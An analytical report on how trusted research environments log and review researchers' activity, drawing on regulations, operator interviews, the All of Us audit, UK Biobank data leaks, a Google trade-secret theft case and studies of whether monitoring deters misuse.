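The ONS tells researchers that its Secure Research Service is "continuously monitored" and that all ways of connecting to it are under "continuous compliance monitoring". Its access conditions do not specify what it records, who reads the records or how long it keeps them. If the service still works as Goldacre's review described, it logs keystrokes and mouse activity continuously, but staff check these logs when someone raises a concern rather than continuously. Researchers could easily take "continuously monitored" to mean that somebody is watching.

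The wording may also refer partly to where and how people connect, since the access conditions are mostly about this. Every dataset has an access level, and a project takes the strictest level among its datasets:

| Level | Where researchers may work |
|---|---|
| 1 | A supervised Safe Room, or a SafePod or SafePoint secure room |
| 2 | As level 1, or the office of an approved organisation |
| 3 | As level 2, or the researcher's home, if the organisation has approval for this |

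Researchers working from home must use their organisation's device and secure network, and may connect only from their registered address. Nobody may connect from outside the UK. Connection records would help staff check most of these conditions without recording the session. The ONS can suspend researchers who break these conditions, and can impose further sanctions.

Researchers may not use a mobile phone while connected, except to receive log-in codes, and this condition is much harder to check. Staff might see a phone in a Safe Room, but the server's logs cannot show one on a desk at home. Compliance there depends mostly on trust and on the researcher's fear of sanctions.

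The ONS could say more about its logging without revealing much to an attacker. Verily, for example, publishes what its activity logs contain and how long it keeps them.

### The duties compared

The table sets out the duties in each text. For SATRE, it covers only the governance rules described above.

| Text | What to record | Must anyone review it? | How often? | How long to keep it | What users are told |
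|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act definition | Not specified; the provider must be able to supervise all processing | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Article 73 | Access and activities | Regular audits of the environment; no explicit duty to read users' logs | Not specified | Access logs at least one year; activity logs as long as audits need | Not specified |
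| TEHDAS2 specification (not binding) | Access, transfers and administrators' actions; processing in one requirement | Yes | "Regularly" | Access logs at least one year, preferably five | No specific notice about logs |
| SATRE governance rules | Records traceable to each user | Audits of the organisation | Not specified | Archive at the end of the project; no set period | No specific notice about logs |
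| Digital Economy Act | Left to accreditation | Left to accreditation | Left to accreditation | Left to accreditation | Left to accreditation |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Events the organisation selects; sessions if it adopts AU-14 | Yes, under AU-6 | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Notice before log-in |
| ONS access conditions | Not stated | "Continuously monitored" | Not stated | Not stated | That monitoring takes place |

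The European texts do not specifically require organisations to notify researchers about logging, but general data protection law requires organisations to tell people what personal data they collect and why. This includes logs about a named researcher.

The AU-6 control in NIST SP 800-53 has the clearest requirement to review logs, and it binds US federal systems. The TEHDAS2 specification has a similar requirement but no legal force, and the ISO 27001 control applies only to certified organisations that have not excluded it. None of the three sets a minimum interval, so an operator that promises a data owner "regular log review" could mean a daily software check or a single afternoon of review each year.

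A data owner can specify in its contract who will review sessions, how often, and what share of them. If the logs are video, reviewing even a small share takes many hours. In a TRE that records 4,500 hours a week, a 1 per cent sample is 45 hours, more than a full-time job for one person watching at normal speed.

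## How often operators read the logs

Few operators publish how often they read their logs. Interviews with staff, and discussions among staff, suggest that many TREs keep logs in case something goes wrong and read them only then. The ONS treated its keystroke logs this way at the time of Goldacre's review.

### What operators told interviewers

Kavianpour and colleagues invited 73 people from 42 organisations for interviews. Twenty-two accepted, most of them technical staff. They represented 19 TREs, 16 of them in the UK. Each interview took about two hours. A nondisclosure agreement covered confidential information, and the researchers anonymised the answers, so participants could admit weaknesses without embarrassing their employers.

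The TREs relied mainly on training researchers to protect against misuse. Only a few participants described ways of observing what researchers did. Besides the TRE that recorded sessions and could monitor keystrokes, one used Darktrace security software to detect people running a screenshot tool on their own laptops, two kept a full log from log-on to log-off, and another planned to log activity.

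At least four of the 19 TREs therefore used a measure of this kind. The number may be higher, because the researchers did not publish a complete list of measures for each TRE. The study has no figures for how often anyone opened the logs or watched the recordings.

In the best-equipped TREs, software checked some of the logs. Some operators logged all activity, followed it on dashboards and received automatic reports. In one arrangement, when software detected an abnormal pattern, it opened a ticket and emailed both the technical team and the data owner. Telling the data owner is a useful safeguard because someone outside the TRE then knows that there is unusual activity to explain.

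Many TREs had little or no automated auditing, so their staff would have had to search the logs by hand. Even a manual search would not have helped much where the audit trails lacked detail. One TRE hoped to improve its logs of data copied between machines and to track users' behaviour better.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

No participant reported an incident serious enough to require notifying a regulator. Two acknowledged smaller lapses, in which a researcher asks for a data export that the rules do not allow. The operator then reviews the case and may issue a formal warning or retrain the researcher. Staff can catch these requests during output checking, without an activity log.

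Another participant said the operator had mistakenly given a researcher a column that normally held hospital names but also contained some private addresses. The operator withdrew the data and supplied a corrected version. The researcher could see the addresses, but this did not count as a release of data because they never left the TRE.

A researcher who looks up a neighbour and exports nothing is much harder to catch. Suppose researchers in these 19 TREs had looked up people they knew on ten occasions. If each look-up had a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of all ten going undetected would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1 per cent. A clean record is therefore strong evidence that no such look-ups happened if the operator would catch half of them, but weak evidence if it would catch only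 one in twenty.

Misuse may still be rare. Operators vet researchers and usually make them sign an agreement, and a researcher who breaks it can lose their job in the most serious cases. But an operator whose logs record little would report no incidents whether its researchers behaved well or not.

### A "comfort factor" for data providers

At a community meeting in March 2023, people who build, run and use trusted research environments (TREs) agreed that many TREs do not actively monitor their logs or set up alerts on them, according to the notes in UK TRE Community's *Breakout discussions*. Operators used logs mainly to monitor their own systems, for example to see whether a server was working, rather than to check on researchers.

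The notes describe logging as often "just a comfort factor for data providers". Operators might never read the logs and would eventually delete them. Participants still thought the logs were worth keeping, because the logs gave data owners confidence and staff could consult them after an incident.

That confidence is justified only if someone discovers a problem by other means before the operator deletes the log. A data owner who believes that staff check the logs for misuse may be falsely reassured.

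Collecting the logs did not seem to be the difficulty. One participant in the discussion reported that a TRE on Amazon's cloud was logging essentially everything. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, wanted more records of what happens inside applications, in addition to records from the hardware. According to the notes, there was "lots of pushback" against monitoring users' activity, with the anonymisation of logs given as an example, but who objected is not recorded.

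Anonymous logs would still show that a server had failed or that an unusual query had run, but not who ran it, unless the operator kept a separate key linking the entries to names. Without such a key, the operator could not meet the European requirement for identifiable logs.

The participants agreed that operators need detailed logs of data access when researchers can see identifiable records about individuals. They ran out of time before deciding how much these logs add when the data are de-identified. That question is important because TREs generally replace patients' identities with codes before researchers see the records.

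Someone also said that, in their experience, users generally disregard the details of data governance. This is only one person's impression, but it is worrying for TREs that rely mainly on training.

In its meeting agenda, RSE TRE Community (2023) scheduled only 25 minutes for the discussion, at the same time as a session on TRE architectures, and described the community as still in its infancy. The notes are good evidence that people in the field were familiar with unread logs, but they cannot show what share of TREs left their logs unread.

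### How operators score their own logging

Some operators have published self-assessments against SATRE, in which they score each statement 0 if they do not meet it, 1 if they meet it but could improve substantially, and 2 if they are satisfied. One statement is a recommendation to record who accesses which datasets and when.

The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre gave itself a 1 for this statement in October 2023 and commented that real-time logging would improve matters. SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre (HIC), University of Dundee* (2026) gives the same score and comment nearly three years later. In 2023 the centre also gave itself a 0 for logging how input data are modified, and admitted that staff did not always follow its end-of-project process exactly. That process should include archiving the logs. By 2026 the centre had raised its score for the process to 2.

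The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, also gave itself a 1 for recording access to datasets. SATRE's *Alan Turing Institute Data Safe Haven* explains that each dataset belongs to one project and that only that project's members can reach it. The institute does not track when individual members open a particular dataset. If a dataset leaked, the institute could list who had permission to open it, but that list would not show who had opened it or when.

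The institute delivers its desktops through Apache Guacamole, which can record sessions, so it could collect more detail without buying a new product. According to its assessment, the institute does not actively look for mistakes in how the TRE is set up, although someone reading its firewall logs would see unexpected connections.

Two other operators gave themselves a 2 for the same statement. SATRE's *Grampian Data Safe Haven (DaSH)* says the Scottish operator keeps a database of who may use which data and for how long, has turned on audit logs for project storage, and has an event log that generates alerts. In SATRE's *Eastern England SDE* (2026), an English health-data TRE bases its score on a database of projects and a public register of how data are used. The database and register show who has permission to use the data, which is roughly what the Turing Institute records, but the Turing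 Institute gave itself a lower score.

The scores are therefore a poor way to compare operators. They are also about what an operator records, and none of the four answers covers how often anyone reads those records.

These assessments do show some automated monitoring. Grampian uses alerts, and the English operator uses Amazon security services that report possible problems to its service desk. Such alerts are better at detecting an intruder or a badly configured server than an approved researcher who misuses an approved dataset.

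DARE UK, a national programme that supports TREs, reports in its *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025* (2026) that most TREs work under well-established security frameworks and adopt standards such as ISO 27001. That standard includes a control on logging, which is a reason to think that practice has improved since the workshop, but a certificate does not show how much of a log staff analyse or what they look for.

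### How many reviewers it would take

If the logs are video, reviewing all of them would require a large staff. Assume, as in the earlier example, that 300 researchers together produce 4,500 hours of recordings a week, and that each reviewer works 37.5 hours a week, watches at eight times normal speed and never pauses. These figures are not measurements from any TRE.

| Share of recordings watched | Recorded hours | Hours of watching at eight times speed | Full-time reviewers |
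|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,500 | 563 | 15 |
| 10% | 450 | 56 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 90 | 11 | 0.3 |

Watching everything at eight times speed would take one reviewer for every 20 researchers. Even that is optimistic, because a table that was on screen for 16 seconds would pass in two. If reviewers slowed to normal speed for just 5 per cent of the footage, the work would rise from 563 hours to about 759, enough for 20 full-time reviewers. They would also need to understand statistics and know each project's approved purpose to judge whether an unusual query was improper.

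Operators do not have spare staff on this scale. In 2023 the Dundee operator wrote that one dedicated person was not enough for information governance, although by 2026 it considered its resources adequate. The Turing Institute's legal and data protection teams had no staff dedicated to its TRE. DARE UK found that staff costs already make up a significant share of TREs' spending, and that around two-thirds of the organisations it surveyed rely on grants as a core source of income.

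Reviewing a 2 per cent sample is manageable, at about 11 hours a week. If each session lasts three hours, the 300 researchers produce 1,500 sessions a week and the reviewer watches 30 of them. The reviewer would watch about five sessions a year from each researcher.

A reviewer who checked 30 sessions a week would be likely to find common bad habits. If one session in ten contained a visible breach, and the reviewer recognised every breach, the chance of finding at least one in a week would be 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96 per cent. The operator could then change its training or software.

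Reviewing a 2 per cent sample of sessions would probably miss a single deliberate look-up. Even in a sampled session, a two-minute look-up takes up only 15 seconds of a replay that runs for more than 22 minutes. If the reviewer notices half of such look-ups, the overall chance of detection is 1 per cent. A researcher who did this once a week for 50 weeks would have about a 60 per cent chance of never being detected, since 0.99<sup>50</sup> is about 0.6.

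Reviewers could improve these odds by targeting sessions rather than sampling at random. They might start with new researchers, unusually sensitive datasets or sessions at odd hours. This works only if these warning signs are related to misuse. Targeting could miss a careful researcher who looks up a neighbour during working hours, on a project that needs the data.

Text logs make better use of reviewers' time than video does. Suppose that each of the 300 researchers runs 100 database queries a week, and a program selects every query that returns records for fewer than five people. If 1 per cent of the 30,000 queries are selected and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes 15 hours a week. That is only slightly longer than the video sample takes, and the program examines every query. Most of the 300 selected queries would probably be harmless, and the program would miss a researcher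 who loaded the whole table and filtered it through a menu.

Video analysis software could reduce the hours further, but people would still have to check what it flags. No TRE described using such software in the interviews or self-assessments.

### A small, British and ageing sample

The interviews covered 16 British TREs, whereas 48 organisations identified themselves as TREs in DARE UK's 2025 survey. The other three TREs were in Canada, Australia and Europe. Kavianpour and colleagues did not report differences between countries, because doing so might have identified participants. Their findings therefore provide little information about logging outside the UK.

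Participation was voluntary, which could bias the results in either direction. Operators with poor logs may have been reluctant to discuss them, which would make the sample look better than the field. But none of the groups that run researchers' code for them, as OpenSAFELY does, agreed to take part, so the study left out the kind of platform that keeps the most informative logs. Most participants were technical staff, who may not have known what their information governance colleagues read. SATRE encourages but does not require self-assessment, so operators that publish their answers may be unusually confident or open.

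The interviews are also more than four years old. An ethics committee approved the study in May 2020, and the paper appeared in September 2022. Four of the 19 TREs used a public cloud at the time, and two planned to move to one. Commercial clouds make it easy to log almost everything, so operators may well hold more logs now, whether or not they have hired staff to read them.

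## What audits and incidents show

Outside audits and documented incidents are better evidence of how much misuse logging detects than operators' descriptions of their own logging, which cannot show this. An auditor can test a control without waiting for anyone to abuse it, and after an incident investigators can often establish whether the logs led to its discovery or only helped to explain it afterwards.

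The US All of Us Research Program publishes the rules of its alert system, and government auditors have examined its security. The programme is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and gives researchers access to health data from more than a million volunteers, which they analyse on a cloud platform called the Researcher Workbench. A Data and Research Center at Vanderbilt University Medical Center holds the data and the logs.

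### What All of Us logs

According to its draft privacy statement for researchers, the All of Us Research Program may log the database queries they run and the files they upload or download, and may keep these logs indefinitely for audits. It keeps data on how people browse the platform for up to 30 days. The statement does not mention recording screens or keystrokes.

Researchers who use the programme's data cannot have their query logs deleted, even by closing their accounts. European data protection law gives people a limited right to have their personal data erased, but the programme tells European researchers that it will keep the logs in case it has to investigate a breach. It also publishes each researcher's name and institution and the purpose of each project, so volunteers can see who is using their data and why.

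### How an egress alert works

The All of Us Research Program bans researchers from downloading participant-level data, meaning records about individual volunteers. According to its *Egress Alert Policy*, the most common cause of an alert is an attempted download, whether accidental or deliberate. The programme responds by shutting down the virtual machine that triggered the alert.

The security and support teams then email the researcher a form. It typically asks what the researcher was doing and whether they were active in the account at that time, since a "no" could reveal that someone else was using it. Anyone who was using SQL, a database query language, has to supply the query so that staff can compare it with the logs. Staff also ask whether any data reached the researcher's own device and, if so, how much, by what method, how quickly, and whether the file contained individual records.

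When the alert involves a high volume of data, the programme also disables the researcher's account automatically. The security team reviews the answers before restoring it.

Operators told Kavianpour and colleagues about alerts that sent messages to staff. The All of Us system also shuts down the machine the researcher is using, which can limit the damage. But it reacts to data that already seem to be moving, so some may leave before the shutdown. Staff ask how much a researcher downloaded, which suggests that the shutdown does not always come first.

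The policy mentions checking researchers' answers against logs only for SQL queries. Staff may have other records to consult, but for some questions they probably have to take the researcher's word. Asking the researcher can clear up an honest misunderstanding, but someone who took data deliberately has good reason to lie.

### Why ordinary analysis sets off alarms

Many alerts have innocent causes. According to the policy, work inside the platform can trigger one even when the researcher has not tried to download anything, such as when a query returns a very large table, a command produces a very long error message, or a notebook prints large amounts of data. Downloading a permitted file of summary statistics can also trigger an alert if the file is over the size limit. Displayed output probably triggers alerts because a cloud platform has to send it to the researcher's browser, which looks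 much like a download.

If misuse is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose researchers run 10,000 sessions in a month and five of them include a large improper download. If the system detects four of the five and also flags 1 per cent of the 9,995 harmless sessions, staff receive about 104 alerts, only four of them real. These figures are invented because the policy does not give the number of alerts or the share that turn out to be misuse. Staff who hear about 25 innocent explanations for every case of misuse could easily become too ready to accept the explanations they are given.

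Each false alarm also interrupts a researcher's work and requires them to fill in a form. The programme advises researchers who regularly trigger alerts to split large jobs into stages, print less and work with smaller subsets of the data. They can also apply to have the limits temporarily relaxed.

All of this advice is about the volume of data moved, because that is what the system measures. Looking up a neighbour's record moves very little data, so it would rarely trigger an alert.

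### The 2025 audit

In September 2025, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published an audit of the programme's security. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the Data and Research Center had some protections in place, but that NIH had not made sure the Center limited researchers' access as the programme's policies required.

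The programme's policies banned all downloads of detailed participant data, but its system still allowed them, according to FedScoop's *NIH database needs cybersecurity improvements, watchdog finds*. Researchers who tried to download the data saw a warning that they were not allowed to, with a box just below it to certify that they would use the download in accordance with the programme's policies. If they ticked the box, the download went ahead.

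The box had some value as evidence, since a researcher who had ticked it could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rules, but it did nothing to stop data from leaving the environment.

The auditors also found that the programme did not stop its internal users from reaching the systems while abroad. They made five recommendations, under which NIH should:

- require the center to block access from abroad without verified approval
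- require it to adopt a control that prevents downloads of detailed participant data, or a "compensating control"
- formally tell the organisations that hold genetic data about the national security concerns, and require suitable protections
- require the center to reconsider how it rates the security needs of its systems, which it had classed as moderate risk
- require it to fix security weaknesses within the time limits in its agreement with NIH.

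NIH agreed to all five recommendations. HHS OIG now lists four as implemented on 1 April 2026 and the one on downloads on 17 April, about seven months after the audit. The auditors wanted the programme to make forbidden actions harder to carry out, and did not recommend more logging or more frequent log review.

The audit may be consistent with the alert policy, even though shutting down a researcher's machine over a download sounds like a technical barrier. The alerts are meant to prevent large-scale downloads, but the ban also covers small ones. A researcher could presumably have ticked the box and downloaded a modest file without triggering an alert. Even a large download might have been partly complete before the shutdown.

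The two documents may also describe different periods, since the alert policy is undated and the programme may have tightened its system in response to the audit. The closed recommendation does not prove that the platform now blocks every download. A compensating control reduces a risk by other means, so a faster or more sensitive alert might have satisfied the auditors.

### UK Biobank data on public websites

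UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, also relied on a ban without technical controls to enforce it, and in its case data leaked.

From 2012 until mid-2024, approved researchers could download most of UK Biobank's data to their own institutions' computers. Its chief executive wrote in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that UK Biobank first found volunteers' data in 2022 on a code repository, a website where researchers publish their programs. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers had accidentally included data with it.

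One exposed dataset contained hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 volunteers, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). UK Biobank has issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to the BMJ article *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The exposed data did not include names or addresses, but Guardian journalists were able to match one volunteer to the data using details of her health that she gave them.

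Activity logs could not have caught these leaks, because the researchers were using copies of the data on their own computers. UK Biobank relied instead on software that searches code repositories daily for volunteers' data. It also made training compulsory, gave researchers a tool to check their code before publishing it, and suspended a major US university's access over one researcher's carelessness.

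About 1,500 institutions had permission to download UK Biobank data before the policy changed, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. UK Biobank can require deletion by contract and audit the institutions, but it cannot see what happens on their computers.

In March 2026 Collins assured volunteers that there had been no data breach and that the accidental uploads were no cause for concern, but a month later UK Biobank learned that its data were for sale.

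### UK Biobank data for sale

On 14 April 2026 a researcher, presumably in China, who asked to remain anonymous emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to an oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), staff then found more than 160 listings that mentioned the project. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

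By then, UK Biobank had moved most research onto its own cloud platform and blocked downloads of its data files. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained individual records. UK Biobank relied only on policy and training to stop researchers from exporting volunteers' data as if they were findings.

In two of the three cases, the lead researcher at a Chinese hospital confirmed that someone outside the approved project had exported data through a registered researcher's account. In one case this person was a postgraduate, and in the other a temporary employee. The third case is still partly unexplained. Staff traced a screenshot in the listing to one hospital's project, but the dataset obtained from the seller to a different project. UK Biobank relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little of it independently.

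The company that runs the platform looks for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, and alerts UK Biobank. The committee describes this monitoring as "after the event". Earlier alerts had led UK Biobank to adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in. This protects against a stolen password, but a researcher who lends an account to a colleague can usually supply the second proof too.

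UK Biobank did not find the listings through this monitoring or through its separate searches for exposed data online. An independent risk expert who advised the committee wrote that without the tip-off UK Biobank might not have known about the sale. The committee's report does not give the dates of the exports, so it is unclear how long the data had been outside the platform.

Within three days of learning about the listings, staff had written to three institutions. They identified the projects mainly by comparing the sellers' samples with internal records of what UK Biobank had supplied to each project. In the third case, the code numbers that replace volunteers' names were enough to link the screenshot to a project. A data owner that gives each project different code numbers can therefore trace a leaked file even if its logs are poor.

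The platform's audit logs did not detect the exports and came into use only later. UK Biobank obtained archived copies going back to mid-2024 from the company that runs the platform, and had begun to review them by the time of the report in June. It expected the review to take some time and warned that the logs might be incomplete. The logs may eventually help to reconstruct the exports.

Better session records would have helped only partly. In the two cases of borrowed accounts, a recording would have shown the registered researcher's name. A reviewer who watched it soon enough might have noticed the export, but would probably have accused that researcher rather than the person using the account.

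On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, not only the people responsible, which cut off analyses that were still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom later reported that they had missed thesis deadlines or might miss them. The committee ruled that the platform must stay closed until UK Biobank could check what researchers took out, and concluded that such checks should make a repeat impossible.

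UK Biobank estimates that manual checks would take about 80 full-time staff for the nearly 5,000 researchers who use the platform each month, or one for about every 60 researchers. Watching every session, as in the earlier example, would take about three times as many staff per researcher, although some of the 5,000 may use the platform only briefly.

UK Biobank also banned the institutions at the centre of the three cases, including two hospitals whose part in the third was still unclear. The bans fit Inoue's (2026) argument in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that audit logs need to be linked to institutions' accountability for what happens to the data afterwards. A hospital that could lose all access has a strong reason to stop its staff from sharing accounts, but a ban also penalises colleagues who followed the rules. Reliable logs would make it easier to penalise only the people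 involved.

### The theft of AI trade secrets from Google

Commercial companies often monitor their staff more closely than TREs monitor researchers, but Google's monitoring did not stop Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, from taking confidential files about its AI technology over about a year.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), Google logged employees' file transfers and recorded where and when they logged in. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked the log-in records for signs of malicious activity. Most trusted research environments have described much less log review.

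Ding took the files between May 2022 and May 2023. The first indictment alleged that he took more than 500 files, and a second in February 2025 alleged more than 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The trade secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights.

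On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google detected the upload within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the files he had uploaded earlier.

Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Google's logs had contained evidence of the theft all that time, but information from outside the logs prompted the search.

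In the first inquiry, investigators relied on Ding's assurances. If they had searched the same history on 8 December, they would presumably have found the earlier uploads then. An alert about one event is a good reason to read the rest of that person's log.

The case also shows the value of keeping logs for a long time. The European minimum for keeping access logs in health research is one year. If Google had kept its network history for only that long, a search on 29 December 2023 would have missed the first seven months of uploads.

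In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge let the trade-secret convictions stand but overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not presented enough evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

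Each of those carries a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

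### Misuse that nobody discovers

Known incidents exclude undetected misuse, so they over-represent the kinds that are easy to discover. For example, an automated search can find data on a public code repository, but looking up data on screen leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

If researchers caused 100 accidental leaks and made 100 deliberate look-ups, and operators discovered 60 per cent of the leaks but only 2 per cent of the look-ups, the record would contain 60 leaks and two look-ups. Accidents would make up 97 per cent of recorded misuse, although they were only half of actual misuse. An operator relying on that record might spend its whole budget on training.

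Incidents discovered by other means are useful for testing the logs because they show what the logs missed. UK Biobank learned from outsiders about three listings that its monitoring had not picked up. If that monitoring caught half of all such exports, it would have a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5<sup>3</sup>) of missing three in a row. If it caught 80 per cent, the chance would be 0.8 per cent (0.2<sup>3</sup>). The monitoring was therefore probably not very sensitive to this kind of export, but three cases are too few for a good estimate. They also may not be independent, since they all involved the same platform and the same missing check.

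Public incident reports can also understate how well monitoring works, because when an alert stops a researcher in time, the operator may deal with it privately. The All of Us program may have stopped serious misuse in this way. Logs may also have deterred people from taking data, which no incident report could show.

UK Biobank had no output checking when the data left, and Google's case involved an employee with wide access to confidential files. Both cases are poor guides to the risks at a national statistical office where staff inspect every result before release. Large exports should be harder there, and more of the remaining risk comes from what researchers read on screen.

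Audits are less affected by this bias because they do not depend on anyone being caught. The inspector general's staff found the tick-box at All of Us by examining the controls, and their finding would have been valid even if no researcher had ever used it. But the audit could not show how many people had ticked the box and kept the data. All of Us could help answer that by searching its download logs, which it may keep indefinitely, and publishing the number.

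## Experiments on whether logging and log review change behaviour

An experiment could measure whether recording deters misuse, which incident reports cannot show. An operator could tell half its researchers that it was recording their sessions, leave the other half unrecorded, and count the misuse in each group. Few if any operators have run such a trial, and it would be hard to do well. Suppose one researcher in 200 misuses data each year and recording halves that rate. The trial would need about 9,400 researchers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, but UK Biobank's whole platform has nearly 5,000 users a month. The operator would also have to detect misuse equally well in both groups while recording only one of them.

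The closest evidence comes from university offices, a hospital, call centres and restaurants, and from decoy computers that criminologists set up for hackers to break into.

### Stated intentions in a university records system

*Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013) tested four things that might make people feel answerable for what they do on a computer: being identifiable, knowing that the system logs them, expecting an audit, and being aware of other people online. Students read descriptions of an imaginary system and rated how likely they were to break its access rules. All four lowered the ratings.

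In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) repeated the test with 318 employees of a large private university who used its student records system in their daily work and could open the file of any current or former student. Each read a short story about a colleague who breaks the rules. In one, an employee called Ethan is curious about how a young man he knows is doing at university, so he looks up the young man's record.

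The employees then looked at four versions of the system's log-in screen. The versions differed in whether they showed a panel with the employee's own photo and name, a display of logged activity, signs that the university audits users, and signs that colleagues were online. For each version, the employees rated the chance that they would do what the person in the story did, from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). The table gives the average change in the rating when each feature was present.

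| Feature | Students, imaginary system (2013) | Employees, their own system (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Being identifiable | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Knowing about logging | −0.85 | −0.23 |
| Expecting an audit | −0.78 | −0.20 |
| Awareness of others online | −0.41 | −0.13 |

The effects of logging and auditing were about a quarter as large among employees as among students. With no displays on the screen, employees put the chance that they would break the rule at about 14 per cent on average. The logging display lowered this by about 2 percentage points and the signs of auditing by another 2. All four displays together lowered it by about 7 points, or about half, which is a small change in absolute terms.

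An exploratory analysis by Vance and colleagues suggests that logging and auditing reinforce each other. After the researchers controlled for how accountable people felt, neither the logging display nor the auditing display clearly lowered intentions by itself, but the two together did. This fits the common-sense idea that people care about a log mainly if they think someone will read it. The result is tentative because the researchers tried several combinations after collecting the data.

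Employees were most willing to break the rules in a story about a professor who asks an assistant for students' ages and grades for a research project. The university's compliance officer had suggested this story because staff often did not realise that the law forbids sharing data in this way. A log is unlikely to deter people who think they are doing nothing wrong, so training has to deal with that kind of misuse.

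Both studies measured what people said they would do. Employees may have understated their willingness to break the rules, especially with their own photo on the screen. Labels pointed out which displays were present or missing, so some people could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Vance and colleagues report that only 27 per cent of those invited completed the survey. Careful employees may have been more likely to reply. The researchers suggest observing real violations before and after an organisation adds the displays.

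### Warning emails at a hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) measured real violations. In the first seven months of 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre detected 444 employees opening, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The centre selected 219 of them at random and emailed them the same night. The email said they had been identified opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 were not emailed. The centre did not discipline anyone until the trial was over.

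| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The system logged both groups in the same way, so the email caused the difference between them. Logging alone did not stop 90 of the unwarned employees from looking again. The trial therefore tests log review followed by a quick response. Everyone in the trial had already broken the rule once, so the trial cannot show how many other employees never looked because they knew about the log.

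Nearly all repeat accesses were to the same patient's record as the first, which suggests that most of these employees were interested in one particular person, as a researcher who looks up a neighbour would be.

The paper's title calls the trial "nonrandomized", although the text describes random selection. The methods section describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which appears to have been left in from another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had an interest in the result. But the gap between 2 and 40 per cent is far too large to depend on the choice of statistical test.

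A more serious limitation is that the centre could count only the repeat accesses its system detected. A warned employee might have asked a colleague to look instead, or looked in a way the system would not flag. The true effect may therefore be smaller than the 95 per cent reduction Jiang and colleagues report. They also warn that the result may not apply fully in other settings.

### What happens when checking stops

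If a quick response deters people, they may behave worse once they realise that nobody is checking. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this at a telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres. Employees earned more if they collected more pledges, so they could gain by inventing them. To discourage this, the company phoned back a sample of donors. Each week it told employees how many of their pledges were found to be false and reduced their pay accordingly.

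In 1994 the company secretly increased its checks at four of the call centres to 25 per cent of pledges, but passed on only some of the results, and at times none, to employees and their supervisors. It could therefore measure false pledges that employees believed nobody had noticed.

When employees stopped hearing about any checks, suspicious pledges rose the following week by about 3 for every 100 that donors confirmed. The average had been about 2 per 100. Smaller reductions in checking had weaker effects. At the first call centre where reported checks fell to zero, 16 of the 39 employees surveyed had more suspicious pledges a week later. Many other employees did not respond to the change, and Nagin and colleagues found that employees' responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them.

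Nobody told the employees that the checks had stopped, but they could work it out quite quickly. The researchers estimated that, with 10 per cent of pledges checked, an employee who regularly cheated would have about a 25 per cent chance of a week without deductions. If three such employees compared notes, the chance that none of them had a deduction would be only 1.6 per cent (0.25<sup>3</sup>).

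If researchers in a TRE talk to each other and find that the operator has never contacted any of them about anything in the logs, they may reasonably conclude that nobody reads the logs, whatever the terms of use imply. Logs that nobody reads may therefore deter people less over time.

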